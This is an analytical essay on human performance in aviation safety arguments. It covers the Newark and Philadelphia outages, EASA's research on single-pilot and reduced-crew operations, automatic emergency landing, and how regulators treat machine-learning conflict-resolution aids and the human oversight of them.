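The effects on staff lasted much longer than the outages. Fortune reported that five controllers went on trauma leave after the first outage, and WHYY's *Air traffic controllers briefly lose radar access again at Newark airport* describes the leave as lasting 45 days. FAA (2025) said that the facility had 22 fully certified controllers for this airspace in May and that the agency could not quickly replace those who were away. Delays continued on days when the equipment worked because there were too few controllers.

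The first outage left fewer controllers for the second, and it may have changed how the remaining controllers worked. A risk calculation that treats outages as independent would miss both effects. A headline in AviationPros' *Newark Controllers Fear for Safety at Airport* (2025) quotes controllers as having no faith in their equipment. After several failures in a few weeks, that distrust may have matched the equipment's actual reliability, but a controller who expects the screens to go black has to leave larger margins and can handle fewer aircraft.

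The FAA responded mainly by reducing traffic for months. On 20 May, it limited Newark to 28 arrivals and 28 departures an hour during runway construction, and 34 of each at other times until late October. It also set these limits because of the construction and the shortage of controllers, so they do not measure how much the outages alone reduced capacity.

The US Transportation Department's Inspector General later audited the transfer of controllers to Philadelphia. Brodsky (2026), in *Transportation Department watchdog cites failures in Long Island air traffic controller transfers*, reports that the audit found no clear link between the transfer and the two 90-second outages. But telecommunications outages at Philadelphia had risen 28% since the transfer, and staffing was nearly 50% below target.

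### A backup that was already broken

The same facility failed again on 21 September 2026, and this time the FAA stopped traffic. A primary circuit failed, and during the switch to the backup the FAA discovered that construction work had already cut the backup fibre. AVweb's *Telecom Failure Disrupts Northeast Air Traffic* notes that the FAA had announced new fibre connections over two separate paths in July 2025, after the Newark outages. Officials gave these explanations in the first days after the failure, and an investigation may correct them.

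If the explanations are right, the facility had been working without its backup line and nobody had noticed. Controllers therefore could not have known that one more fault would cause an outage. Safety arguments often rely on a backup, so the provider has to check continually that the backup works and decide in advance whether to reduce traffic when it doesn't. Reducing traffic is much easier while the primary line still works, because controllers can see and talk to the aircraft throughout the transition.

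Travel Noire's *How A Cut Fiber-Optic Cable Helped Disrupt Thousands Of Flights Across America* cites Reuters' figures of about 9,500 flights delayed or cancelled and more than 100 diverted. No commercial flights arrived at Newark for about eight hours. Boston, which had taken some of the diverted aircraft, temporarily had to stop accepting flights. The example of the 15 aircraft assumed that neighbouring sectors had room, so entries could stop. A provider whose fallback depends on turning aircraft away has to check that its neighbours can take them, possibly while those neighbours are dealing with the same failure.

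Upgrades meant to prevent such failures carry their own risks, as the maintenance at Zurich did. *In its rush to upgrade air traffic control* (Terpstra, 2026) reports warnings that the FAA was moving too fast and with too little coordination. The warnings came in the months before another technology failure forced airlines to cancel thousands of flights.

### Recoveries that leave little record

Überlingen has a minute-by-minute public record because 71 people died, but there may be hardly any record when controllers recover without an accident. In a statement on 28 April 2025, the FAA said that telecommunications and equipment problems at Philadelphia had been resolved, but did not mention that controllers had lost radar and radio. Fortune reported the loss the following week, citing people who asked not to be named because the matter was not public.

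Equipment can make the gap worse. The Zurich centre recorded the output of its main radar computer but not the picture from its fallback computer, and it kept no automatic record of when the audible alert was on or off. Managers at a centre like this would have had trouble learning from an ordinary night in fallback mode, even if they had wanted to.

The missing records distort the evidence in both directions. Controllers probably recover from many failures that investigators never hear about, so accident reports make people look less reliable than they are. But a provider that hears of no accidents may conclude that its fallback is safe when controllers have only just been coping. Zurich had left one controller working alone for years, and each uneventful night could have seemed like evidence that the practice was safe. The absence of reported safety occurrences during the 2023 UK outage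 is more persuasive because an independent panel examined the day in detail, but it still depends on people noticing and reporting what went wrong.

A provider that already records how quickly controllers notice each failure could also record the transition, whatever the outcome. The most useful data would be the number of aircraft in the sector when the equipment failed, the time until that number fell to the manual limit, and the smallest separation between aircraft during that time. If traffic typically stayed above the limit for ten minutes and the safety argument had assumed three, the provider would find out without waiting for an accident.

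## Can one pilot safely replace two?

The Zurich centre let one controller work alone on quiet nights while the other rested. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed a similar arrangement for airliners, with one pilot flying during cruise while the other sleeps. To argue that this is safe, they would have to show that the lone pilot can cope when something fails, that the sleeping pilot can return in time, and that the aircraft will stay safe if the lone pilot collapses.

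### The two proposals

In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots fly the busier parts of the flight together and take turns resting during the cruise. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies the aircraft from departure to arrival. EASA treats single-pilot flight as a possible later stage and expects either kind of operation to be at least as safe as today's two-pilot flights. EU rules currently require two pilots for commercial flights in any jet and in any aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats.

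Airline pilots already spend some time alone at the controls. Under EASA's guidance on "controlled rest," one pilot may nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, and then needs 20 minutes to wake up fully before taking control. On long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that two can stay on duty while others sleep. With extended operations, a pilot would be alone for about two and a half hours at a time, and an airline might need fewer pilots on a long flight.

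*Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019), from Britain's Aerospace Technology Institute (ATI), traces the reduction in cockpit crew from four people in the de Havilland Comet in 1952 to three in a Boeing 747-300 and two in an Airbus A350. According to ATI, the original reason for moving to one pilot was cost, and a possible pilot shortage has since become another.

### What the second pilot does

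A second pilot catches errors, shares the work, gives the first pilot a break and takes over if the first is incapacitated. A sponsor who removes the second pilot has to replace all of this and consider what happens if the replacement fails as well:

| Contribution | What would have to replace it | If the replacement also fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-checking | A system or a person on the ground that checks the pilot's decisions as well as the settings | A mistake stands until the resting pilot returns, or until it has consequences |
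| Shared workload | Automation that helps with checklists, and an autopilot that keeps working after serious failures | The lone pilot flies by hand while diagnosing the failure |
| Relief | Short periods alone, and a colleague who can wake up in time | A pilot dozes at the controls, or leaves them to a colleague who is half awake |
| Replacement | A monitor that detects incapacitation, and automation that keeps the aircraft safe until somebody takes over | Nobody is in control |

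Extended operations keep a second pilot on board, so whatever fills in for that pilot only has to work until they are ready. In single-pilot operations, automation or ground operators would have to help for the rest of the flight. In *Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO*, Matessa, Strybel and colleagues describe supporting a single pilot with advanced onboard automation, piloting support from ground operators, or both. They claim that this could cut costs while maintaining safety. But a ground operator can help only while the data link works, and one who joins during an emergency must first learn what is happening on the flight. If the same electrical failure disables the link and the automation, the pilot loses both kinds of support.

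### The NASA and FAA simulations

NASA began studying single-pilot airline flights in 2012. Johnson's *Reduced Crew / Single Pilot Operations for Commercial Aircraft* describes a three-year effort that used workshops, analysis and simulations to identify the main difficulties. NASA and the FAA then compared crew sizes directly in a motion simulator. *An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations* (Bailey et al., 2017) reports how airline pilots flew normal flights and handled system failures with both pilots working, with one of the two resting, and with only one pilot on board.

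Pilots flying alone reported a significantly higher workload than pairs did, and rated safety and their own performance significantly lower. The pilots still overcame the failures in every configuration.

Both sides can use this result. It shows that one pilot can physically handle some serious failures with present-day equipment, so not every failure requires a second pilot. But the study, like the conflict-tool trials, was far too small to compare rates of rare human failures. The workload ratings also suggest that the lone pilots had less capacity left to handle further problems.

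### EASA's project

EASA commissioned a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to research both proposals. The researchers described how two-pilot crews handle a list of situations, from a routine call to a fire, and examined what would change with one pilot resting. They drew on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) put nine crews in an A350 simulator. The captain left the cockpit and the other pilot flew alone. In one scenario, a passenger fell ill, seemed to recover and then became critical, while the weather closed the most obvious diversion airport. In the other, one hydraulic system overheated and a second failed just as the captain returned.

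The lone pilots rated the mental demand of the medical scenario at a median of 3 out of 10, compared with 7.9 for the hydraulic failures. Individual ratings for the failures ranged from 0 to 10, and two pilots gave a 10. The autopilot worked throughout, which the pilots considered essential. Several said that an older or less automated aircraft would have been much harder to manage.

A second pilot might have caught two errors made by pilots flying alone. One pilot chose to divert to Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed, and realised this only while explaining the decision to the captain. Another accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure, and noticed because the disconnection set off a second warning. However, a second pilot can also miss things. In a different crew, the captain returned and at first chose Lisbon too, having missed a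 notice about the airport.

The lone pilot also had to decide when to call for help. In the medical scenario, four of the nine pilots did so after the first or second call from the cabin. The other five waited until a doctor wanted an immediate diversion. First officers said they would feel pressure not to wake a captain without good reason, and some pilots thought they would have waited longer on a real flight. This reluctance matters for safety because calling early gave the crew more time to share the work. In current two-pilot flight, pilots don't have to justify asking for a second opinion because the other pilot is already in the cockpit.

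The procedure then required the returning captain to wait 15 minutes before acting or joining in decisions, to allow for sleep inertia. The captains broke this rule in 11 of the 18 runs. They had little reason to wait, because the researchers had sent them to a briefing room or the coffee bar and they had not slept. But some also said that a fixed delay would be unrealistic in an emergency. In eight runs, the lone pilot chose an airport before the captain was back on duty, and in four of those the crew later changed it.

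A safety argument therefore cannot assume that pilots will follow the waiting rule just because it is in the manual. A captain who wakes to two failed hydraulic systems and a struggling first officer will probably help, whether or not the captain is fit to.

### Pilots who really slept

The second experiment, described in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia” and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025), did involve sleep. Crews arrived at an A320 simulator at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours' sleep, and the first officer then rested in the cockpit seat while the captain flew. Two crews completed the full two and a half hours. For the other three, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, so the captain had to wake the first officer, and an engine caught fire three minutes later.

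Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The fatigue may have been worse than on a real flight because the researchers had banned caffeine and snacks, which pilots would normally use to stay alert. But the captains were meant to be the alert members of the crew, and one pointed out that an exhausted pilot at the controls might be a bigger problem in an emergency than a colleague who had just woken up.

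The crews with a newly woken pilot dealt with the urgent part of the fire about as quickly as the others:

| Average time after the fire warning | Solo period completed (2 crews) | Solo period cut short (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Crew pushes the fire button | 0.9 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| Crew releases the first extinguisher | 1.0 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Fire warning clears | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

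The last difference comes mainly from one crew, and the researchers did not consider that step urgent. A more worrying result is that one of the three woken first officers judged himself unfit to act. The captain then had to do both pilots' tasks and check his own work, which he did successfully but with more effort.

The similar times do not show that sleep inertia is harmless. Because of the airport closure, the first officers were already awake when the fire started, and those with usable sleep recordings had woken from light sleep. Sleep inertia also tends to affect accuracy more than speed, so a pilot can push the right button promptly and still choose the wrong airport ten minutes later. The experiment was too small to test this, with only five of the planned ten crews recruited.

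Neither EASA experiment had crews fly the same events with both pilots on duty throughout. The results can identify ways extended operations might go wrong, but they can't establish equivalent safety, because that requires knowing whether those crews did worse than ordinary ones, and by how much.

### If the lone pilot collapses

The crews in these experiments had one pilot who was awake and able to act. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, also consider what happens if the lone pilot becomes incapacitated. They put the probability of sudden, complete incapacitation among pilots aged 55 to 65 at about one in a million, presumably per flight hour. Periodic medical checks cannot predict more than half of all incapacitations.

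Simons (2025), an aviation doctor who worked on the EASA project, argues that a loss of consciousness while flying alone might count as a catastrophic failure, because the pilot might not be able to wake the other one in time. For aircraft systems, regulators usually allow a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If they held a lone pilot's collapse to the same standard, and collapses happened once in a million hours, whatever replaced the second pilot could fail in no more than one collapse in 1,000:

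1 in 1,000,000 × 1 in 1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

To show with 95% confidence that the system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 pilot collapses, a sponsor would need about 3,000 simulated collapses without a failure, by the rule of three. It could test the automatic part of the system that many times fairly easily, but it would be hard to wake 3,000 pilots from deep sleep to see whether they take over safely.

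Whatever replaces the second pilot must detect a pilot's incapacitation, keep the aircraft safe and get the other pilot back to work, in that order. A human colleague is good at detection. In a 1971 simulator study of subtle incapacitation, which Zon and Roelen cite, the other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, with an average of 90 seconds. A colleague can see sweating, a change in skin colour or a strange input, and can ask the pilot what is wrong. Zon and Roelen found no instrument that could detect all forms of incapacitation. Cameras can track eyelids but may fail if the pilot wears sunglasses or the light is poor, and pilots are unlikely to accept sensors attached to their bodies.

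Other methods of detecting incapacitation are slower. If a member of the cabin crew checks on the pilot every 15 minutes, a collapse will go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew. Software can check for illogical inputs, but a pilot in cruise may have no reason to touch anything for long periods. The aircraft could periodically require a response, as vigilance devices on trains do, but this would sometimes interrupt the pilot.

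False alarms are also a problem because complete collapses are so rare. A monitor that gave one false alarm in 1,000 hours would give about 1,000 for every real collapse. Each one could wake the resting pilot, and crews would learn to distrust the monitor. Making it less sensitive would reduce false alarms but make it more likely to miss a pilot who is confused or slowly losing consciousness.

A delay before the resting pilot can help may do no harm if the aircraft is flying level on autopilot and nothing else goes wrong. The safety argument is weakest when one event affects both pilots. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, the pilots have roughly 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The pilot flying has to put on a mask at once, and the other has to wake up, understand what is happening and do the same. The researchers assumed that a suitable aircraft would start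 an emergency descent by itself, but they were unsure whether a sleeping pilot could react in time.

*Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) surveyed European pilots, who mentioned fatigue more often than any other form of incapacitation or impairment, including collapse. Many had fallen asleep at the controls or seen a colleague do so. Having two pilots therefore doesn't guarantee that either is alert, but this is a poor reason to remove one of them.

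A toilet break can take the only active pilot away from the controls, just as an illness can. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average, which is less than the time they are planned to fly alone. A pilot who can't wait has to hand over to a colleague who may still be groggy from sleep inertia, which can last up to 35 minutes after waking. Pilots in the A320 experiment thought this might be harder to manage than fatigue. Shorter solo periods would help, but the other pilot would get less sleep.

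### The 2025 verdict

Zon and Roelen concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated." EASA accepted this conclusion in June 2025, using current cockpits as the reference. It listed five unresolved areas: monitoring for incapacitation, fatigue and drowsiness, sleep inertia, cross-checks, and physiological needs.

This is not a finding that extended operations are more dangerous. The researchers could not judge how well several systems under development would work, including those for monitoring the pilot and briefing the one who returns, because the manufacturers had not given them details. But the burden of proof is on the sponsor, and a regulator should not give credit for equipment it has not been allowed to examine.

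EASA has since redirected its rulemaking towards better cockpit technology for two-pilot flights. Its longer-term idea is a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload, monitors crew alertness and detects incapacitation. Manufacturers would have to prove these functions in normal two-pilot service before EASA considered using them to justify a smaller crew. According to AFM's trade press report *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025), Airbus was expected to continue its research.

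It makes sense to introduce the technology with two pilots first, because the second pilot can catch its mistakes. Airlines could also record whether the monitor or the second pilot detects a problem first. But years of good results would not show how a pilot behaves alone, how soon a reluctant first officer wakes the captain, or what the captain can do three minutes after being woken. A sponsor would need to test those claims in separate trials, with pilots who are really asleep and failures they do not expect.

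### The manufacturers and the pilots

The best argument for smaller crews is historical. Airlines removed the radio operator, navigator and flight engineer as technology took over their work, and flying became much safer over the same decades. *Single Pilot Commercial Operations*, a Delft University of Technology thesis, argues that single-pilot flights need not be less safe merely because the crew is smaller. Two people can also mislead or distract each other, and the NASA and FAA study shows that a lone pilot can sometimes cope.

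Every earlier crew reduction left at least two pilots, which weakens this argument. When an airline removed the flight engineer, the remaining pilots could still check each other, and one could replace the other. Removing one of two pilots takes away both protections, even if automation can do all of that pilot's routine work. Flying has also become safer for many other reasons, so the historical trend can't show how smaller crews affected safety.

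The EASA findings are now the strongest evidence the pilots' associations have. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) had already warned that removing highly qualified people from the cockpit would harm safety. Pilots later called the findings a validation of their concerns, though "not a final verdict," in a statement carried by Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. In North America, *A Gamble with Safety* (2024), from the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), adds that flying in pairs helps pilots learn. Pilots in the A320 experiment also raised this point, since a first officer learns little while the captain is asleep.

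A manufacturer can fairly reply that EASA's conclusion concerns today's cockpits and that the researchers tested small groups without the new equipment. The associations have jobs to protect and manufacturers have aircraft to sell, so neither side's confidence counts for much without evidence. Some objections remain even with that equipment. An automatic check can compare a runway's length with the distance the aircraft needs, but Zon and Roelen doubted that current technology could check every decision a pilot makes, such as whether to trust a doctor's changing account of a sick passenger.

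The financial argument for extended operations also depends on regulators relaxing the limits on pilots' working hours, which manufacturers do not control. Zon and Roelen expected little economic benefit without this change, and they found no sign that it would happen. ECA believes that the purpose of the proposal is to stretch those limits. If regulators did relax them for crews who rest in flight, a lone pilot who woke the other early might leave the crew without enough rest to reach the destination legally. Pilots in the A350 experiment worried that this would make them even more reluctant to call for help. A schedule that relies on uninterrupted sleep would therefore weaken the safety argument for extended operations.

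### Automatic landing as a last resort

Some small aircraft already have an emergency automatic landing system that can replace the pilot. It chooses an airport, flies there, announces the planned landing by radio, lands and stops. A passenger can start it with a button, and it can also start automatically if it detects that the pilot may be incapacitated. The system is a backup for the pilot, the reverse of most aviation automation.

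Garmin's Autoland system had its first reported emergency use in December 2025, when it landed a Beechcraft King Air near Denver. The operator said that both pilots were conscious, that they had put on oxygen masks after the cabin lost pressure, and that they decided to leave the system on after it started by itself. Early accounts assumed that the pilot was incapacitated, because the system had broadcast an automatic message saying so. The flight is good evidence that the system can complete a landing in real conditions, but it did not test the system with an unconscious crew.

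It also shows why a last resort can be held to a lower standard. The system was wrong about the pilots' condition, but this did little harm because it landed the aircraft safely. If nobody on board can fly, even a system that succeeds only nine times in ten would save nine of every ten aircraft that would otherwise crash.

The same system could make an airliner more dangerous if an airline used it to justify removing a pilot. Take the earlier rate of one collapse in a million flight hours, and suppose that a second pilot lands safely after 999 collapses in 1,000:

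| Who lands after a collapse | Success rate | Expected crashes per billion flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 1,000 |
| An automatic system | 90% | 100 |
| A second pilot | 99.9% | 1 |

The success rates are invented, but the comparison does not depend on their exact values. If an aircraft already flies with one pilot, the sponsor has to show that the system is better than having nobody to take over when that pilot is incapacitated. To replace the second pilot of an airliner, the sponsor has to show that the system would take over at least as well as that pilot, and that something else can do the second pilot's other work on flights when nobody is incapacitated. An airline could also install the system and keep both pilots, to protect against the rare event that incapacitates them both.

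## What changes when the automation uses machine learning?

Conventional automation follows rules that engineers wrote, so an assessor can read them and work out where they might fail. With machine learning, engineers collect examples, such as recorded traffic and the clearances controllers gave, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers in a model until its outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, which makes it harder for the sponsor to list the degraded modes and for controllers and pilots to notice when they are in one.

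### Wrong without a fault

A learned system can give bad advice while everything in it works as its developers intended. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose questions that analysts can ask wherever an AI system passes information to a person. The table applies some of them to an imaginary aid that recommends how to resolve conflicts:

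| Weakness | Example | What the controller sees |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The aid occasionally gives bad advice about a routine crossing | A normal recommendation |
| Bias | Its errors mostly involve slow propeller aircraft | Normal recommendations, with a pattern that emerges only over many of them |
| Instability | A tiny change in a radar position turns "go left" into "go right" | Advice that keeps changing |
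| Poor robustness | Its advice gets much worse in unusual conditions | A normal recommendation |
| Hidden uncertainty | It displays a guess and a near-certainty in the same way | Two recommendations that look equally sound |

Only the instability is obvious on the screen.

Unusual conditions may lie outside the operational design domain, the set of conditions the system is designed for. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that developers also use this domain to choose the model's training data. A condition they overlook is therefore likely to be missing from both the training data and the tests. A warning at the edge of the domain would help, but Larwood and colleagues point out that the edge can be hard to detect, and that how to check whether a domain is right is still an open research question.

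Updates can change which conflicts the aid gets wrong. Suppose a provider tests a new version on 10,000 recorded conflicts, 200 of them near temporarily closed airspace. The old version gave bad advice on 200 conflicts, including four near closed airspace. The new one gives bad advice on 100, including 30 near closed airspace. The overall error rate has halved, but the rate near closures has risen from 2% to 15%. Controllers who have learned over two years that the aid handles closures well will now trust it where it is most often wrong. A conventional tool can also get worse after an update, but engineers can usually trace the effects of a changed rule. The effects of retraining are harder to trace because it changes many numbers in the model at once.

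The aid can also deteriorate if nobody touches it, because the traffic changes and no longer resembles the examples.

### A climb that looks right

Suppose an airliner is flying to a repair base with its landing gear locked down. The extra drag limits its climb to 250 feet per minute, compared with the normal 1,500 for its type. It is at 18,000 feet, and so is another aircraft on a crossing path. In four minutes they will be less than 5 miles apart, so one of them has to be at least 1,000 feet above the other by then.

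The aid receives each aircraft's type, position, level and speed, but nothing about its landing gear. These values are all within the normal range, so no warning appears. The aid recommends a climb to 19,000 feet, which solved many similar conflicts in its training data.

| Time left | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4:00 | The recommendation appears |
| 3:30 | The controller sees that 19,000 feet is free and gives the clearance |
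| 3:00 | The aircraft starts to climb |
| 2:20 | A normal aircraft would have reached 19,000 feet, but this one is at about 18,170 |
| 2:00 | The controller notices the slow climb and has to find another solution |
| 0:00 | Without further action, the aircraft is at 18,750 feet, 250 feet too low |

The controller made a sensible check and still accepted bad advice. Bainbridge's point about computers that decide faster than people applies here, because the controller could judge only whether the advice looked acceptable.

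The missing information was available to people. The pilots knew about the landing gear and could have refused the climb, and the previous controller might have mentioned the gear. A controller working without the aid might also have wondered why the aircraft was so slow, and turned it instead of having it climb.

A conventional tool could make the same mistake if its table of climb rates assumed a normal aircraft. But an engineer could find that assumption in the table and list aircraft that climb poorly among the tool's limitations. In the learned aid, the assumption isn't written down anywhere, so the developers would discover it only if someone thought to test the aid on an aircraft with its gear down.

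### Who decides at each level

EASA classifies AI systems by how they share work and authority with people. EASA (2026) describes four levels. Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, also sets out how the agency divides Levels 1 to 3. The examples in the last column are illustrative:

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system processes information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | It sorts traffic recordings overnight |
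| 1A | It helps a person gather and analyse information | It highlights two converging aircraft |
| 1B | It helps a person decide | It recommends a climb |
| 2A, cooperation | It carries out tasks at a person's direction | The controller chooses a solution and the system sends the clearance |
| 2B, collaboration | It can start tasks itself and negotiate with the person | It sends some clearances unless the controller objects |
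| 3A | It runs the operation, and a person oversees it and can intervene | It resolves every conflict, and the controller steps in occasionally |
| 3B | It runs the operation, and nobody can intervene | It resolves every conflict without a controller |

Kirwan places the important threshold between 2A and 2B, because civil cockpits have nothing like 2B today. It also matters for the safety argument, because it changes what happens when a person does nothing. At Level 1, a controller who is too busy to respond gives no clearance, so bad advice has no effect, though the conflict remains. One of the prototypes Kirwan describes, an assistant for tower controllers, can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them, so a bad action goes ahead if the controller is too busy to respond. The sponsor then needs evidence of how quickly controllers detect a wrong action, as well as how well they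 choose between options.

The levels describe formal authority, which may differ from practice. If controllers accept 99% of a Level 1B system's recommendations almost immediately, the system is making most of the decisions.

In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance on Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent, and invited comments until 12 August. If nobody can intervene, the sponsor cannot claim credit for a human fallback, and the equipment alone has to meet the whole safety target.

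### EASA's 2025 proposal

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It contains detailed specifications, called DS.AI, for Level 1 and Level 2 systems in all areas of aviation. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a website about drone rules, these clauses bear on people's roles:

| Clause | What it covers |
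|---|---|
| DS.AI.010, scope | Excludes systems that could fail catastrophically, systems that keep learning in service, and some others |
| DS.AI.040, compliance | The organisation defines its processes and documents its risk assessment and human oversight measures |
| DS.AI.130, risk assessment | The organisation grades hazards from H1 (fatalities) to H5 (no effect), estimates their likelihood per hour, derives an assurance level and keeps monitoring the risk |
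| DS.AI.170, human-centred design | The system has to provide explanations that operators can use, support shared situation awareness, allow tasks to move between person and system, and help manage errors |

Whether DS.AI.010 excludes a system depends on what the sponsor assumes about people. For example, bad advice from a conflict aid could lead to a collision. A sponsor might argue that the advice would not be catastrophic because the controller would reject it, and that TCAS would protect the aircraft if the controller didn't. Boeing's grading of MCAS relied on pilots in much the same way. An optimistic claim about controllers could therefore bring a system within the scope of rules that are meant to exclude it.

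DS.AI.170 covers explanation most directly. It also affects takeover and workload, because a system that can pass tasks to a person can do so at a bad time. If the aid stops giving advice whenever traffic becomes unusual, the controller gets the whole task back just as it becomes harder. A trial should therefore measure the controller's workload after such a handover.

EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for this rulemaking, bases the work on guidance in a 2024 concept paper. An earlier draft of that paper had separate headings for managing errors and managing failures. The distinction is useful, but failure management can help only if something or somebody detects the failure. In the slow climb example, the aid had no failure to report. Slides that EASA presented in November 2025 also show over-reliance moving into the human factors objectives. That seems right, since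 a sponsor can test for over-reliance in a simulator.

According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the consultation was due to last three months, but EASA's comment tool gives a closing date of 10 March 2026, a month later than that. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, to build the specifications into the rules for each area of aviation. The plan lists Regulation 2017/373, which governs air traffic service providers, and the rules on controllers' licences, ground equipment and airworthiness. In its September 2026 paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA still described the first step as a proposal, and mentioned neither the result of the consultation nor a second proposal. For now, a European provider that wants to install a conflict aid that uses machine learning must make its safety argument under the existing change rules.

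### How the AI Act reaches aviation

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in all industries. It affects aviation mainly through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. When the European Commission adopts aviation rules about AI systems that serve as safety components, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. These requirements would therefore apply to a conflict aid through aviation rules, which is why EASA presents its proposal as a response to the Act.

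Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight. The system's design has to enable the people who oversee it to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely

These provisions cover what the design makes possible. The aid in the example would have met the override requirement, because the controller could have withheld the clearance, but the controller had no reason to withhold it. The sponsor still needs evidence that controllers reject bad advice often enough and soon enough.

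In air traffic control, a stop button is also only as safe as the takeover that follows it.

Kirwan writes that the Act currently rules out large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, in safety-critical systems. I think this overstates the law, which sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and oversight but doesn't ban these models by name. They would still have great difficulty meeting those requirements.

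### The FAA and the joint standard

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* first distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in service, rather than starting with levels of human authority. It favours gradual introduction, beginning with low-risk uses. It also warns against describing AI systems as though they were people, since this can obscure who is responsible for them.

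In practice the two agencies are not far apart, since EASA's proposal excludes systems that keep learning. The FAA also belonged to the rulemaking group that helped EASA develop the proposal, along with Boeing, Thales and Amazon, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. The main difference for a human performance argument is that EASA's levels require the sponsor to state who decides what, while the FAA's distinction concerns whether the system in use is still the one that was tested, and a sponsor needs to establish both.

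Industry is writing a joint standard for developing and certifying aviation products that use machine learning, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues report in *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation* that it focuses on models that are fixed before they enter service, and on assurance levels for technical systems. Compliance would therefore be evidence about the product, and a provider would still have to find out whether its controllers can work with the product. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) describe the standard as "forthcoming" in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* and use its earlier number, AS6983.

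They also report that some learned systems, such as one that recognises runway signs, have fitted into conventional development processes up to assurance level C, which normally applies to systems whose failure would be classed as major. They say the standard methods are not enough for more serious failures.

### Does a human decision-maker make the system safe?

EASA says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough to resolve doubts about a learned system, although sponsors often answer them by saying that a person makes the final decision. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that, to intervene, a person needs enough understanding to recognise that action is necessary and enough control to take it. An organisation that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so creates an illusion of control.

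They also distinguish between taking over from a failed system and detecting errors in one that is still running, so a sponsor needs separate trials of the two.

For a conflict aid, the claim that a person makes it safe requires at least three things:

- **Time.** Suppose an independent check takes 90 seconds. With 12 recommendations an hour, the controller would spend 18 minutes of each hour checking. With 30, it would take 45 minutes, which is impossible for someone who also has to talk to pilots.
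- **Independent information.** The controller needs a source that can be right when the aid is wrong. One of Kirwan's cockpit prototypes directs a startled pilot to the instruments that matter. The pilot remains in charge, but if the system picks the wrong instruments, the pilot may not see the evidence of its mistake.
- **A workable alternative.** Rejecting the advice has to leave the controller with another solution and enough skill and time to use it. In the example, a turn might have worked with two minutes left, but probably not with 30 seconds left.

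Suppose these conditions are only partly met, so that controllers accept 60% of the aid's bad advice, and the aid gives bad advice on one conflict in 500. If controllers solve the conflict whenever they reject the advice, they mishandle 0.12% of conflicts. CARA's nominal error probability for routine traffic handling is 0.3%, so the combination would do better than a controller alone. But the controller stops only 40% of the aid's errors, and most of the improvement comes from the aid's accuracy.

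In unusual conditions, the aid might be wrong once in 20 conflicts. If controllers still accept 60% of the bad advice, they mishandle 3% of these conflicts, ten times CARA's routine value. If one conflict in 100 is unusual, the average across all conflicts is about 0.15%, half the routine value. A provider could reasonably accept this trade-off. But its reason for introducing the aid would be the aid's accuracy in ordinary traffic, and it should not claim that the controller protects against the unusual cases.

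### Monitoring, backups and limits

An input monitor compares the current traffic with the aid's training data and withholds the aid's advice if the two differ too much. Suppose one conflict in 1,000 lies outside the design domain, and the monitor flags 90% of these but also 2% of ordinary conflicts. Of every 100,000 conflicts, it will flag 90 correctly and 1,998 by mistake. That is too many false alarms for a warning, but the monitor can still be useful if it only withholds advice. The controller then solves about 2% of conflicts unaided, which also provides some practice. But a monitor that checks only the aid's inputs might miss a slow climber, since every input value in the example was normal.

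A conventional backup can sometimes replace human checking altogether. Christensen and colleagues studied such a backup for ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. ACAS X's designers calculated the best advisory for each situation in advance, but the resulting tables need hundreds of gigabytes of memory, and a current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes. A neural network can approximate the tables in much less memory, but it will get some advisories wrong.

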